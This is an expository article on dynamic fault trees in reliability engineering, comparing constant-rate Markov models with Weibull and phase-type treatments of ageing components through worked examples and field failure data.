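# Non-exponential failure times in dynamic fault trees: phase-type and semi-Markov models

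## Dynamic fault trees, Markov chains and the memoryless assumption

A fault tree is a diagram that reliability engineers use to work out how component failures combine to cause a system failure. The basic events at the bottom each represent the failure of one component at a random time. Gates above them pass failures upward according to fixed rules. The root is the top event, the system failure whose probability the analyst wants. *Fault tree analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2015) traces the method to Bell Labs in the 1960s, where engineers developed it to analyse a ballistic missile. It is now used in certifying aircraft, nuclear plants and industrial machinery.

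The static fault tree, the original kind, has only a few gates. An AND gate fails when all its inputs have failed, an OR gate when any one has, and a voting gate when a given number have. *DFTCalc* (Arnold, Belinfante and colleagues) gives the example of a car that fails if the motor, the battery or the starting mechanism fails, which is a single OR gate over three basic events. Whether a static tree has failed by time t depends only on which components have failed by then. If the components are independent, the analyst can combine their probabilities of failure by time t using the ordinary rules of probability, whatever distributions those probabilities come from. Static trees therefore put no restriction on how components age, and the restriction came in only with gates that depend on the order of failures.

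### Gates for order, spares and dependence

*Dynamic Fault-Tree Models for Fault-Tolerant Computer Systems* (Dugan, Bavuso and Boyd, 1992) explains the need for new gates with a system of three parts: an active unit, a standby unit, and a switch that brings the standby into use. If the active unit fails first, the switch activates the standby, and the system survives a later failure of the switch. But if the switch fails first, the standby cannot take over, and the system fails when the active unit does. A static tree cannot distinguish these cases because the same two components have failed in both, so Dugan and colleagues added gates that can. A tree with such gates is called a dynamic fault tree.

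The **priority-AND gate** fails only if its inputs fail in a stated order, by convention from left to right. *Analysis of non-Markovian repairable fault trees through rare event simulation* (Budde, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a general electrical failure, which happens only if the circuit breaker fails before a short circuit occurs. Ruijters and Stoelinga point out that making the right-hand input fail sooner can make the system safer, because that input then more often fails before the left-hand one, and the gate does not fail. They think this is often a sign of a modelling mistake or a poor design.

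The **spare gate** has a primary component and one or more spares. When the primary fails, the first available spare replaces it, and the gate fails when no spare remains. The failure rate of a waiting spare is its in-service rate multiplied by a dormancy factor between 0 and 1. A cold spare has a factor of 0 and cannot fail before use. A hot spare has a factor of 1 and fails at the same rate as a unit in service, so a hot spare gate is equivalent to an AND gate. A warm spare has a factor in between, like a spare tyre, which wears more slowly in the boot than on the road. Arnold and colleagues, however, use "warm" for a dormancy factor of 1. Several gates can share one spare, which goes to the gate whose primary fails first.

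The **functional dependency gate** has a trigger and a set of dependent components, all of which fail when the trigger fails. The standard example is a network element whose failure cuts off every processor attached to it. In a system without repair, this gate is only a convenience, since an OR gate over each dependent component and the trigger has the same effect.

Dugan and colleagues also defined a sequence-enforcing gate, which prevents failures from occurring out of order, whereas the priority-AND gate only checks whether they did. A cold spare gate can usually replace the sequence-enforcing gate.

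The cardiac assist system, a common test case that Arnold and colleagues use, combines these gates. Its processor unit has a primary and a backup under a spare gate, and a functional dependency disables both if either the crossbar switch or the system supervisor fails. The motor unit has a backup motor that needs a switching component, and a priority-AND gate counts that component's failure only if it happens before the primary motor's. The pump unit has two pumps that share one cold spare. An OR gate at the top joins the three units.

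Definitions of the gates differ in some edge cases, mostly those involving simultaneous failures. If one trigger disables two primary components at once and they share a spare, the tree does not determine which one gets it. Ruijters and Stoelinga warn that different tools resolve this tie differently. *One Net Fits All* (2018) addresses such ambiguities by defining all the gates in a common notation, Petri nets. These ambiguities do not affect two independent components with continuous lifetimes, because the probability that they fail at exactly the same moment is zero.

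### From a tree to a Markov chain

Dugan and colleagues solved their trees with software that converted each one into a continuous-time Markov chain, a process that is always in one of a set of states and jumps between them at rates that depend only on the current state. A rate of λ from one state to another means that, in a very short time dt, the process makes that jump with probability λ dt. The software starts from the state in which everything works. For each working component, it adds a transition, at that component's failure rate, to a state in which that component has also failed. It repeats this from every new state until the top event has occurred or no working components remain. A state consists of the set of failed components and, where it matters to a gate, the order in which they failed.

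Take the circuit breaker and the short circuit under a priority-AND gate. Let the breaker fail at rate λ and the short circuit occur at rate μ. There are five states:

- State 0: neither event has happened.
- State 1: the breaker has failed.
- State 2: the short circuit has occurred, with the breaker intact.
- State 3: the breaker failed and then the short circuit occurred. This is the top event.
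- State 4: both have happened in the harmless order.

Boyd, in *An Introduction to Markov Modeling*, a tutorial for NASA engineers and others in the field, suggests picturing probability as a gas that starts in one vessel and seeps into the others through one-way pipes. The probability of a state changes by what flows in minus what flows out. Writing P₀ to P₄ for the probabilities of the five states at time t, and a prime for the rate of change:

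P₀′ = −(λ + μ) P₀

P₁′ = λ P₀ − μ P₁

P₂′ = μ P₀ − λ P₂

P₃′ = μ P₁

P₄′ = λ P₂

These are the Kolmogorov equations of the chain. At time zero P₀ is 1 and the others are 0. The first equation gives P₀ = exp(−(λ + μ)t). Putting that into the second gives P₁ = exp(−μt)(1 − exp(−λt)), which is the probability that the short circuit has not yet occurred times the probability that the breaker has failed. Integrating μP₁ from 0 to t then gives the probability of the top event:

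P₃ = 1 − exp(−μt) − (μ/(λ + μ)) (1 − exp(−(λ + μ)t))

When the two rates are equal, this reduces to ½(1 − exp(−λt))², which is half the failure probability of an AND gate because the two identical components are equally likely to fail first.

A cold spare needs only three states because the spare cannot fail until the primary has. The chain moves from "primary working" to "spare working" to "failed", with each transition at rate λ, so the probability of failure by time t is 1 − (1 + λt) exp(−λt).

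The same method applies to larger trees. *Advanced Fault Tree Applications using HARP* (Dugan, Bavuso and Boyd, 1993) gives the example of a computer with three processors, two memories and a bus. Because the processors are interchangeable, a state only needs to record how many of each part still work. From the initial state (3, 2, 1), the chain moves to (2, 2, 1) at three times the failure rate of one processor, to (3, 1, 1) at twice the failure rate of one memory, and to system failure at the failure rate of the bus.

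The method's weak point is the number of states. With n distinct components there are 2ⁿ possible sets of failed components, even ignoring the order of failure. The 1992 paper truncated the chain and bounded the resulting error. For a cluster of sixteen processors with hot spares, stopping after two component failures gave 123 states and an upper bound on the failure probability about six times the lower one. Including a third failure took 961 states and brought the bounds to within one per cent of each other, but the running time rose from 99 seconds to 2,653 on a workstation of the day. Later tools delay the growth in states. DFTCalc, for instance, builds the chain piece by piece and compresses each intermediate result before adding the next piece. Dynamic fault trees are still converted to Markov chains. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes a toolchain that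 turns trees of attacks and faults into dynamic fault trees, which a Markov-chain solver such as Storm can then analyse.

### Hazard rates and three families of lifetimes

The rates in these chains are constants, and that commits the analyst to one particular kind of lifetime. To see which kind, let T be the time at which a component fails, F(t) the probability that it has failed by time t, and f(t) the corresponding probability density. The hazard rate is

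h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t))

so that h(t) dt is the chance that a component which has survived to time t fails in the next instant dt. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency, compares it to the reading on a speedometer, which gives the speed at this moment and may be different at the next. The division by 1 − F(t) is what separates the hazard from the density. Few people die at 105, because few reach that age, but the hazard for those who do is very high. The hazard also determines the whole distribution, since the probability of surviving to time t is exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the hazard added up from 0 to t.

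For many products, the hazard follows a bathtub curve. It starts high and drops over the first weeks or months as defective units fail, stays roughly level for most of the useful life, and rises again as parts wear out. Three common distributions cover the main parts of this curve, but no single standard distribution reproduces all of it. In the table, Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density, and z = (ln t − m)/s.

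| Lifetime | F(t) | Hazard rate h(t) | Shape of the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, rate λ | 1 − exp(−λt) | λ | Constant |
| Weibull, shape k and scale η | 1 − exp(−(t/η)^k) | (k/η)(t/η)^(k−1) | Falls if k is below 1, constant at 1, rises above 1 |
| Lognormal, parameters m and s | Φ(z) | φ(z) / (s t (1 − Φ(z))) | Rises from zero to a peak, then declines towards zero |

The exponential is the Weibull with k equal to 1, so the Weibull shape is a convenient measure of how far a component departs from a constant rate. NIST's example is a fuel pump with shape 1.5 and scale 8,000 hours, in a car that runs 800 hours a year. After five years, or 4,000 hours, the fraction of pumps that have failed is 1 − exp(−0.5^1.5), or about 30%. The pump's hazard grows with the square root of its age, so it is twice as high at four years as at one. A lifetime is lognormal if its logarithm is normally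 distributed. The lognormal suits damage that grows by repeated multiplication, as a crack may do, but it is awkward for a part that wears out because its hazard eventually falls with age.

### Why a constant rate makes age irrelevant

An exponential lifetime is memoryless: however old the component is, its remaining life has the same distribution as that of a new one. The proof takes two lines. For a component that has already survived to age s,

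P(T > s + t, given T > s) = P(T > s + t) / P(T > s)

= exp(−λ(s + t)) / exp(−λs) = exp(−λt) = P(T > t)

A lifetime is memoryless if the probability of surviving past s + t equals the probability of surviving past s times the probability of surviving past t, for every s and t. The exponential is the only continuous lifetime distribution with this property.

In the breaker example, suppose the chain has just entered state 1. The breaker may have failed after an hour or after a year, and the wiring has aged accordingly. If the time to a short circuit is exponential, the remaining time has rate μ in either case, so predicting the chain's future requires no information beyond the state "breaker failed". Arnold and colleagues rely on the same property when they combine the small chains for separate components into one. When one of two competing events happens first, the remaining delay for the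 other keeps its old rate.

The argument fails for a component that ages. If lifetimes are Weibull with shape 2 and scale 1, a new component fails within the next 0.1 time units with probability 1 − exp(−0.01), or about 1%. For a component that has already reached age 0.5, the probability is 1 − exp(−0.11), or about 10%. A single "working" state covers both cases, and no one transition rate is right for it. The state would have to include the component's age, which is continuous, and in general the age of every surviving component, so a finite list of states would no longer be enough.

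A Markov chain can still be used with non-constant failure rates if every component has been running since time zero. Each component is then as old as the system, and Frattini, Bovenzi and colleagues note in *Reliability Indices* that a single clock describes them all. The equations keep their form, with a time-dependent rate λ(t) in place of λ. This does not work for a cold spare, because its age starts when it enters service. Boyd makes the same distinction for a multiprocessor whose parts have rising or falling hazards. With hot spares the model is still a Markov chain, though one with time-dependent rates, but with cold spares it is not Markovian.

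In their 1992 paper, Dugan and colleagues list a constant failure rate for every component among their assumptions and leave systems that violate it to "more sophisticated techniques". The tutorial of the following year repeats the point. Tools have only partly relaxed this assumption. Budde and colleagues report that numerical methods for fault trees still usually handle only exponential lifetimes and combinations of them.

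### Two ageing units, solved exactly

A small example lets us compare any approximation with the exact answer. Two identical, independent units each have a Weibull lifetime with shape 2 and scale 1, and the mission length is t = 0.1. The mean lifetime of a unit is about 0.89, roughly nine times the mission length. The distribution function is F(t) = 1 − exp(−t²), and the hazard is 2t, which is proportional to age. Because the mission is so short, F(t) is close to t² and the density f(t) is close to 2t. A single unit fails during the mission with probability about 0.01.

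Trees this small can be analysed without a Markov chain. In *Formal Probabilistic Analysis of Dynamic Fault Trees in HOL4*, Elderhalli, Ahmad and colleagues (2018) proved formulas for each gate that hold for general continuous lifetimes, and checked the proofs with a theorem prover, a program that verifies every logical step. Three of those formulas are enough to solve the example.

In a **hot pair**, both units run from the start, and the system fails when both have failed. The probability of system failure by time t is the product of the two units' failure probabilities, F(t)², which to leading order is t⁴, or 1 in 10,000 at t = 0.1.

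**Priority-AND.** Both units again run from the start, but the system fails only if unit A fails before unit B. If B fails at time u, the probability that A has already failed is F(u). The probability that the system fails by time t is therefore the integral of f(u)F(u) from 0 to t. To leading order, the integrand is 2u · u² = 2u³, so the integral is t⁴/2, or about 5 in 100,000. As with equal constant rates, this is half the result for the hot pair.

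With a cold spare, the system fails by time t if the primary fails at some time v and the spare, new at that moment, fails within the remaining t − v. The probability is the integral of f(v)F(t − v) from 0 to t. To leading order the integrand is 2v(t − v)² = 2t²v − 4tv² + 2v³, which integrates to t⁴ − (4/3)t⁴ + ½t⁴ = t⁴/6, or about 1.7 in 100,000.

The next term is −t⁶ for the hot pair and −t⁶/15 for the cold spare, so the leading-order figures are about 1% and 0.4% too high. The last column below gives the corresponding result for units with a constant failure rate λ, found by expanding the chain solutions above for small λt.

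| Arrangement | Exact formula | Ageing units, leading order | Value at t = 0.1 | Constant rate λ, leading order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot pair | F(t)² | t⁴ | 9.90 × 10⁻⁵ | λ²t² |
| Priority-AND | ∫ f(u)F(u) du | t⁴/2 | 4.95 × 10⁻⁵ | λ²t²/2 |
| Cold spare | ∫ f(v)F(t − v) dv | t⁴/6 | 1.66 × 10⁻⁵ | λ²t²/2 |

The last two rows differ only in the age of the second unit. In both arrangements, one particular unit must fail before the other. Under the priority-AND gate, the second unit has been ageing since the mission began, while the cold spare is still new when the first unit fails. With constant rates, the two arrangements have the same probability of failure to leading order. With ageing units, the cold-spare arrangement is a third as likely to fail. A model that discards ages cannot capture this difference, however well the analyst chooses its rates.

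Each further failure in a sequence adds another nested integral, and Ruijters and Stoelinga judge direct integration impractical for larger trees. Analysts therefore return to state-based models and must choose how to handle component age. They can ignore it and keep constant rates, represent it by splitting each lifetime into several exponential phases, or give each state a clock that restarts on entry.

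## The case for keeping constant failure rates

With constant failure rates, each component needs only one parameter and adds as few states as possible to the Markov chain. Analysts can defend constant rates without believing that individual parts are memoryless, because the available data can support little more detail and because, in several results, the shape of the lifetime distribution does not affect the answer.

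### When the data contain only a rate

To estimate a Weibull shape parameter, an analyst needs the ages at which individual components failed. Many data collections record only the number of failures and the total operating time, which together give a rate. The 2020 update of *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events*, a compilation for US commercial nuclear plants, gives rates for failures over time and probabilities for failures on demand, such as a pump that does not start. The US regulator's risk models use these figures as inputs. Each rate comes with a gamma distribution that describes uncertainty about the rate's value but does not show whether the hazard rises or falls with age.

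In *Revisiting Drenick's failure law of complex equipment*, Collins and Huzurbazar regard the exponential as the obvious choice when an analyst knows only the mean time to failure. The choice also has a formal justification, because the exponential has the highest entropy of all distributions of a non-negative quantity with a given mean, and so adds the least information beyond that mean. MIL-HDBK-217F, a US military handbook for electronics, recommended essentially this method, in which the analyst adds up the failure rates of the parts. It has drawn heavy criticism, and Collins and Huzurbazar think the exponential is a poor model for most types of component.

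The failure rate may be so uncertain that refining the shape of the failure-time distribution seems a misplaced effort. *Disk failures in the real world*, by Schroeder and Gibson, draws on replacement records for about 100,000 disks. The manufacturers' datasheets implied an annual failure rate of at most 0.88%, but operators replaced about 3% of disks less than five years old each year. Part of the gap comes from differing definitions of failure, since one vendor reported finding nothing wrong with 43% of returned disks. Still, a rate that is wrong by a factor of 3.4 makes the failure probability of a redundant pair wrong by a factor of more than 11. That is a good reason to work on the rate first, but the shape also matters because an error in it multiplies the error in the rate.

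The assumption would also be nearly correct if components spent their working lives on the flat part of the bathtub curve. Some recent data on hard drives support this. In *Are Hard Drives Getting Better?* (2025), the cloud storage company Backblaze reports on about 317,000 drives. It estimated the hazard at each age directly, by dividing the number of failures by the number of days that drives of that age had run. The hazard was about 1.3% a year in the first year, stayed fairly even for most of the drives' lives, and then climbed steeply to a peak of 4.25% at ten years and three months. However, the company retires some drives that still work, and if it tends to retire the ones most likely to fail, the curve looks flatter than it should.

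Schroeder and Gibson found no such plateau in the five-year log of one computing cluster. Replacement rates rose from year to year, nearly doubling early in the cluster's life, and in the fourth and fifth years were seven to ten times what the datasheets implied. Both sets of disks were in data centres, so an analyst cannot assume a constant failure rate from the component type alone.

### Pooled failures from many repaired parts

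The failures of a large assembly can arrive at a constant rate even when its parts age. Telephone engineers were the first to see this effect, in calls arriving at an exchange. Each of the thousands of subscribers calls rarely and irregularly, but the combined stream looks like a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a constant rate and the gaps between them are exponentially distributed. According to Collins and Huzurbazar, Palm published the first proof in 1943 and Khintchine later gave a more rigorous one. Drenick proved the equivalent result for equipment in 1960.

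Drenick's theorem gives conditions under which the time between system failures approaches an exponential distribution as the number of parts grows, whatever the lifetime distributions of the parts. The system must fail whenever any part fails, which a fault tree represents as an OR gate over all the parts. The parts must fail independently, and a new part must immediately replace each one that fails. The system must have run long enough to reach equilibrium, so that the ages of its parts are thoroughly mixed. No part may contribute more than a negligible share of the total failure rate, and a new part must be unlikely to fail almost immediately.

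A short calculation shows why. Let part i have mean life μᵢ and lifetime distribution Fᵢ. If an observer arrives at a random moment long after the start, the remaining life of the part has density (1 − Fᵢ(y))/μᵢ at y. Over a period x that is short compared with the part's life, Fᵢ(y) is close to zero, so the chance that this part fails within the period is about x/μᵢ. Multiplying over all the parts gives

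P(no system failure within x) ≈ (1 − x/μ₁)(1 − x/μ₂) … ≈ exp(−x Σ 1/μᵢ)

When a system has many parts, only their mean lives affect the timing of system failures. These failures come so often that any period of interest is short compared with the life of each part. The last failure is also almost no help in predicting the next one, which will probably involve a different part.

In Collins and Huzurbazar's simulations, a system of only ten parts with gamma-distributed lifetimes had a nearly exponential failure time, though systems that mixed Weibull, gamma and lognormal parts needed more parts. They also considered nuclear plants, which can contain over 40 miles of piping with thousands of elements in series. They modelled one element as passing through worsening stages of damage, with non-exponential times between stages. When they sampled systems of 1,000 such elements, the system's failure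 time looked close to exponential.

Drenick's theorem is a good argument for constant failure rates in basic events that represent whole assemblies, such as a computer that technicians have repaired for years. The argument is weaker for individual parts and new equipment. Krohn (1969), in *Hazard Versus Renewal Rate of Electronic Items*, distinguishes two quantities that engineers often draw with the same bathtub curve: the hazard rate of a part that fails once, and the renewal rate of equipment that is repaired and returned to service many times. Drenick's theorem gives a constant renewal rate for the equipment but doesn't imply a constant hazard rate for each part.

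For new equipment, the result can fail completely. Suppose n identical Weibull parts start new, and the system fails when the first of them does. The probability that all survive to time t is

exp(−(t/η)^k)ⁿ = exp(−n(t/η)^k)

which is again a Weibull distribution with the same shape k. A thousand new parts with shape 2 have a first failure with shape 2, and adding more parts never makes it exponential. *Failure of Complex Equipment* (1953) already treated equipment with all its parts new separately from equipment long in operation. Between these two conditions, as PTC's *Constant Failure Rate*, a guide for users of reliability software, describes, the system's failure rate starts low, rises as the parts age, falls as new ones replace them, and settles after a series of shrinking oscillations. Many systems never get that far. *Renewal Model of Reliability for Series Systems* finds that equipment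 often does not last long enough to reach the steady state. A cold spare fresh from its box is a long way from equilibrium too.

Schroeder and Gibson's cluster is a direct test of the theorem, because it pooled the failures of about 3,400 disks. The time between replacements would have been close to exponential if the theorem's conditions had held, but the best fit was a Weibull with shape 0.71, and the squared coefficient of variation was 2.4, against 1 for an exponential. Replacements were also bunched together: the correlation between the numbers of replacements in consecutive weeks was 0.72, and two disks failed within the same hour four times as often as the fitted exponential predicted. This matters for redundant storage, which loses data if a second disk fails while the system is still rebuilding the contents of the first.

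The shape parameter of 0.71 describes gaps between replacements anywhere in the cluster, so it is compatible with individual disks wearing out. A rising replacement rate over five years would by itself make the gaps more variable, but Schroeder and Gibson still rejected the exponential distribution within single years and even within six-month periods. They point to conditions shared by all disks in a room, such as temperature, as a reason failures are not independent. If so, the independence assumption is wrong, and giving each disk a better lifetime distribution would not correct it.

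### Long-run availability and the evidence from field data

For repairable systems, analysts often want the availability, the fraction of time that the system works. A single part's long-run availability is its mean life divided by the sum of its mean life and mean repair time. Frattini and colleagues note that this holds under very general conditions and does not require exponential distributions. If the parts fail and undergo repair independently, analysts can calculate the long-run availability of any static tree from the long-run availabilities of its parts.

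Barlow and Proschan (1972), in *Availability Theory for Multicomponent Systems*, proved a similar result for a series system whose working parts stop, and do not age, while technicians repair the failed one. If part i has mean life μᵢ and mean repair time νᵢ, the long-run availability is

1 / (1 + Σ νᵢ/μᵢ)

for arbitrary distributions of life and repair. A pump with a mean life of 1,000 hours and a mean repair time of 10, in series with a valve that averages 2,000 and 40, gives 1/(1 + 0.01 + 0.02), or about 97%. Exponential lifetimes with the right means give exactly the right answer here.

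*Markov Modeling of Availability and Unavailability Data* (Buchholz and Kriege, 2014) provides field data both for and against constant failure rates. Buchholz and Kriege took nine logs from a public archive of computer system failures, including logs from supercomputers at Los Alamos, a French computing grid, office PCs, web servers and peer-to-peer networks. For each log, they compared how long machines stayed available with several fitted distributions. Because tests on very long logs reject almost any distribution, they repeatedly drew 30 observations at random and averaged the resulting p-values, which measure how compatible the sample is with the fitted distribution.

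The exponential fit worst on all nine logs, with an average p-value never above 0.053, while the Weibull's was between 0.08 and 0.51. The squared coefficient of variation of the data ran from about 1.9 to 19, so the periods were more variable than an exponential allows, with many short ones and a few very long ones. A falling hazard, the opposite of wear-out, produces this pattern. So does a mixture of reliable and unreliable machines, even if each fails at its own constant rate. Because Buchholz and Kriege pooled machines as if they were identical, their results don't show that each machine had a falling hazard. The periods also ended for reasons other than broken hardware, so these logs are weak evidence about how physical parts age.

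The exponential model, however, gave better long-run figures. For the French grid, it gave an availability of 0.814, which agreed with the log. The Weibull gave 0.929 and the lognormal 0.982, although both fitted the distribution of period lengths much better. Their errors came from their fitted means. The average outage lasted 7.4 hours, but the fitted Weibull had a mean of 2.4 hours and the lognormal 1.5. For an analyst who wants only long-run availability, accurate means therefore matter more than the shape of the distribution. Over shorter periods, the shape mattered too. The exponential model settled quickly at its long-run value, while models that followed the data more closely dipped below that value, even when the machine started in working order.

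When a system has spares, its long-run fraction of time down depends on more than mean failure and repair times. Suppose a unit of the running example, with Weibull shape 2 and scale 1, has an identical cold spare, and one technician takes exactly 0.1 time units to restore a failed unit to new condition. The system is down only if the unit in service fails before the other one is ready. The long-run fraction of time down is about 0.04%, compared with about 0.6%, or 16 times as much, for exponential units with the same mean life. The difference arises because ageing units rarely fail within 0.1 time units of a changeover, which the mean life does not reflect.

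### Matching a rate to the running example

Since a static tree without repair needs only each component's failure probability at mission time, an analyst can always find a constant rate that reproduces it. If F(t) is the true probability at mission time t, the rate is

λ = −ln(1 − F(t)) / t

and the static tree then gives the exact probability of system failure at that time. The catch is that the match holds for one mission length only. For the ageing unit of the running example and a mission of 0.1, the matched rate is 0.1. If the mission doubles to 0.2, the true failure probability is about 3.9%, but the old rate gives 2.0%.

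An analyst who knows only the mean life has to set λ to its reciprocal instead. The table compares both choices with the exact answers for the two ageing units.

| Arrangement | Exact | Rate matched to the mean (λ = 1.128) | Rate matched at mission time (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | 0.00995 | 0.107 | 0.00995 |
| Hot pair | 9.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.14 × 10⁻² | 9.90 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Priority-AND | 4.95 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.69 × 10⁻³ | 4.95 × 10⁻⁵ |
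| Cold spare | 1.66 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.91 × 10⁻³ | 4.97 × 10⁻⁵ |

An exponential model with the same mean life overstates the failure probability of one unit by a factor of about 11. The mission covers only the first ninth of the mean life, when an ageing unit rarely fails, but the exponential model assumes the same hazard throughout the unit's life. Redundancy increases the factor to about 115 for the hot pair and 356 for the cold spare.

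These errors are conservative, so a cautious engineer might accept them. With a falling hazard, however, a constant rate underestimates the chance of early failure. A Weibull unit with shape 0.5 has a 36% chance of failing within a tenth of its mean life, whereas an exponential unit with the same mean has a chance of less than 10%.

Matching at mission time corrects the first three rows. The hot pair is a static AND gate, so its result must be correct. The priority-AND result is also correct, but only because the two units are identical and so equally likely to fail first. The failure probability for the cold spare is still three times too high. The matched rate of 0.1 is an average over the whole mission, but the spare starts new and serves only the later part. An ageing spare that covers half the mission is about a quarter as likely to fail as one that covers all of it, whereas a constant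 rate makes it half as likely.

The size of this error depends on the shape parameter k. When failure probabilities are small, assuming a constant rate multiplies the calculated risk for one cold spare by Γ(2k + 1)/(2Γ(k + 1)²), where Γ is the gamma function. This factor is 1 for k = 1, 3 for k = 2 and 10 for k = 3. For k = 0.5 it is about 0.64, so the constant rate understates the risk, because the spare enters service at the most dangerous point of its life. With k = 2, adding a second cold spare raises the factor from 3 to 15. An analyst could correct the single-spare case for k = 2 by giving the spare a third of the primary's rate, but would need the exact answer first to choose that fraction.

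### Components that must fail in order

The priority-AND gate loses its accuracy when its two inputs age differently. Let A be the component that must fail first and B the other, with Weibull shapes k_A and k_B. Early in life, a Weibull failure probability is close to a power of time, so we can write F_A(u) ≈ a u^(k_A) and F_B(u) ≈ b u^(k_B), where a and b depend on the scales. The priority-AND integral from the running example, again taken from 0 to t, becomes:

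P = ∫ f_B(u) F_A(u) du

≈ ∫ b k_B u^(k_B − 1) · a u^(k_A) du

= a b t^(k_A + k_B) · k_B/(k_A + k_B)

≈ F_A(t) F_B(t) · k_B/(k_A + k_B)

The product F_A(t)F_B(t) is the probability that both components fail during the mission. The fraction k_B/(k_A + k_B) is the share of those cases in which they fail in the stated order, and it depends only on the shape parameters. With constant rates both shape parameters are 1, so the share is one half even if one component fails a thousand times as often as the other.

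Suppose a part prone to early defects has shape 0.5, a part that wears out has shape 3, and each has a 1% chance of failing during the mission, so that both fail with probability 1 in 10,000. If the gate requires the defect-prone part to fail first, this happens in 3/3.5, or 86%, of the cases where both fail, and the gate fails with probability 8.6 × 10⁻⁵. If it requires the wearing part to fail first, the share is 0.5/3.5, or 14%, and the probability is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. The constant-rate model gives 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both orders, which is about 40% too low for the first and 3.5 times the correct value for the second.

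The timing of the failures explains the difference. Half of the defect-prone parts that fail during the mission do so in its first quarter, while half of the wearing parts that fail do so in roughly its last fifth. So when both parts fail, the defect-prone one usually fails first.

No pair of constant rates can correct this while the failure probabilities stay small, because the share remains one half whatever the rates. The analyst could get the right value for the gate only by giving at least one component the wrong failure probability, which would cause errors wherever else that component appears in the tree.

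## The case for phase-type distributions

A constant rate cannot correct these errors because a single "working" state does not track wear. The phase-type method splits that state into several phases, and a component passes through one or more of them before it fails. Every phase has constant rates, so the model is still a Markov chain, but the time to failure no longer has to be exponential. In *On the Use of Phase Type Distributions in Reliability Modelling of Systems*, Neuts and Meier (1981) used phase-type distributions for both failure and repair times in systems with few components. The resulting Markov chains were typically large, but their regular structure allowed efficient algorithms.

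### The failure-time formula

A phase-type distribution is the distribution of the time that a finite Markov chain takes to reach an absorbing state, which it never leaves. For a component, that state is failure. Two things specify a distribution with m phases:

- The initial vector α is a row of m probabilities, one for starting in each phase.
- The rate matrix T has m rows and m columns. Off the diagonal, the entry in row i and column j is the rate of jumps from phase i to phase j. Each diagonal entry is minus the total rate of leaving that phase, including by failure.

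The rates of failing directly from each phase follow from T. They form the column τ = −T**1**, where **1** is a column of ones. Okamura and Dohi (2016), in *PH Fitting Algorithm and Its Application to Reliability Engineering*, give the distribution function and density as

F(t) = 1 − α exp(Tt) **1**

f(t) = α exp(Tt) τ

Here exp(Tt) is the matrix exponential, I + Tt + (Tt)²/2! + …, where I is the identity matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that a component starting in phase i is in phase j at time t. The row vector α exp(Tt) therefore gives the probability of each phase at time t, and multiplying by **1** adds these to give the probability of survival.

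The cold spare with two exponential units is an example. With α = (1, 0) and a matrix T whose rows are (−λ, λ) and (0, −λ), the formula gives 1 − (1 + λt) exp(−λt), as before. A single component can have the same distribution if it passes through two phases of wear.

The hazard rate, f(t)/(1 − F(t)), is a weighted average of the failure rates in τ, where each phase's weight is the probability that a component still working at time t is in that phase. The hazard rate changes with age because surviving components move between phases, although the individual rates stay constant.

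### Arrangements of phases and their hazards

The common families differ in how they connect the phases. In the table, n is the number of phases, and it is at least two in the Erlang and hypoexponential rows.

| Family | Arrangement | Hazard rate | Squared coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erlang | In series, all with the same rate | Rises from zero towards the phase rate | 1/n |
| Hypoexponential | In series, with rates that may differ | Rises from zero towards the slowest rate | From 1/n to 1 |
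| Hyperexponential | In parallel, with one chosen at the start | Falls towards the slowest rate | Above 1 |
| Coxian | In series, with a possible failure from every phase | Can rise, fall or do both | 1/n or more |

An Erlang component starts in its first phase and can fail only from its last, so its hazard starts at zero. In a hyperexponential population, the components that drew a fast phase fail early and the slow ones remain, so the population's hazard falls. As with the pooled logs of Buchholz and Kriege, a good hyperexponential fit is therefore not evidence that any individual machine improves with age.

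A Coxian distribution can produce a bathtub curve. Suppose a component leaves its first phase at a rate of 10 a year, then either fails (10% chance) or enters a series of three slow phases (90% chance). Its hazard starts at 1 a year and drops almost to zero within months, as the first phase empties. It rises again years later, when survivors reach the last phase.

All these families are acyclic, meaning that a component never returns to a phase it has left. Okamura and Dohi describe a standard form for such distributions, in which the phases are in series, ordered by increasing rate, and the component may start in any of them. This form has 2m − 1 free parameters, compared with m² + m − 1 for an unrestricted α and T. With four phases, that is 7 instead of 19. The reduction matters for fitting because different matrices can produce the same lifetime distribution, and an analyst cannot use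 recorded lifetimes to choose between them.

### What the density theorem promises

Phase-type distributions can approximate any distribution of a positive quantity as closely as desired, given enough phases. Pulungan and Hermanns note in *A Construction and Minimization Service for Continuous Probability Distributions* that the acyclic ones suffice. Mathematicians call this property density, which is unrelated to the probability density f(t).

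A simple construction shows why it holds. An Erlang lifetime with n phases has a squared coefficient of variation of 1/n, so it is nearly constant when n is large. To approximate a distribution F, we divide time into steps of length δ. With probability F(jδ) − F((j − 1)δ), we give the component j phases to pass through, each with rate 1/δ, so that it fails at about time jδ. As δ shrinks, the failure-time distribution approaches F. The construction is wasteful, however, because with steps of 0.01 it needs 300 phases to cover the running example's Weibull up to time 3.

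The theorem does not give the number of phases needed for a given accuracy. It also concerns the absolute difference between two distribution functions, whereas reliability work often depends on the relative error in a small probability. An approximation that is never off by more than 0.01 may still be useless for a component whose true failure probability is 0.001.

Phase-type distributions with any finite number of phases have two limitations. Very early in life, F(t) is proportional to t^j, where j is the smallest number of jumps from new to failed and so is always a whole number. A Weibull with shape 1.5 grows as t^1.5, so the ratio of the approximation to the true value goes to zero or infinity as t approaches zero. Very late in life, the hazard of any phase-type distribution settles at a positive constant, unlike that of a lognormal or a Weibull with shape 2. The late limitation seldom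 matters for a fault tree, because few components survive that long, but the early one affects short missions and highly reliable parts.

### From a basic event to a small chain

The circuit breaker and the short circuit under a priority-AND gate show how the phases enter a tree. Let the breaker now wear out in two phases, each with rate 2λ, so that its mean life is still 1/λ. The short circuit keeps its constant rate μ. State 0, in which neither event has happened, splits into state 0a, with the breaker in its first phase, and state 0b, with the breaker in its second. The equations for the route to the top event become:

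P₀ₐ′ = −(2λ + μ) P₀ₐ

P₀b′ = 2λ P₀ₐ − (2λ + μ) P₀b

P₁′ = 2λ P₀b − μ P₁

P₃′ = μ P₁

If the short circuit occurs first, the chain moves from 0a or 0b to the harmless states, as before. The gate needs no change because it reacts only to the breaker's final jump.

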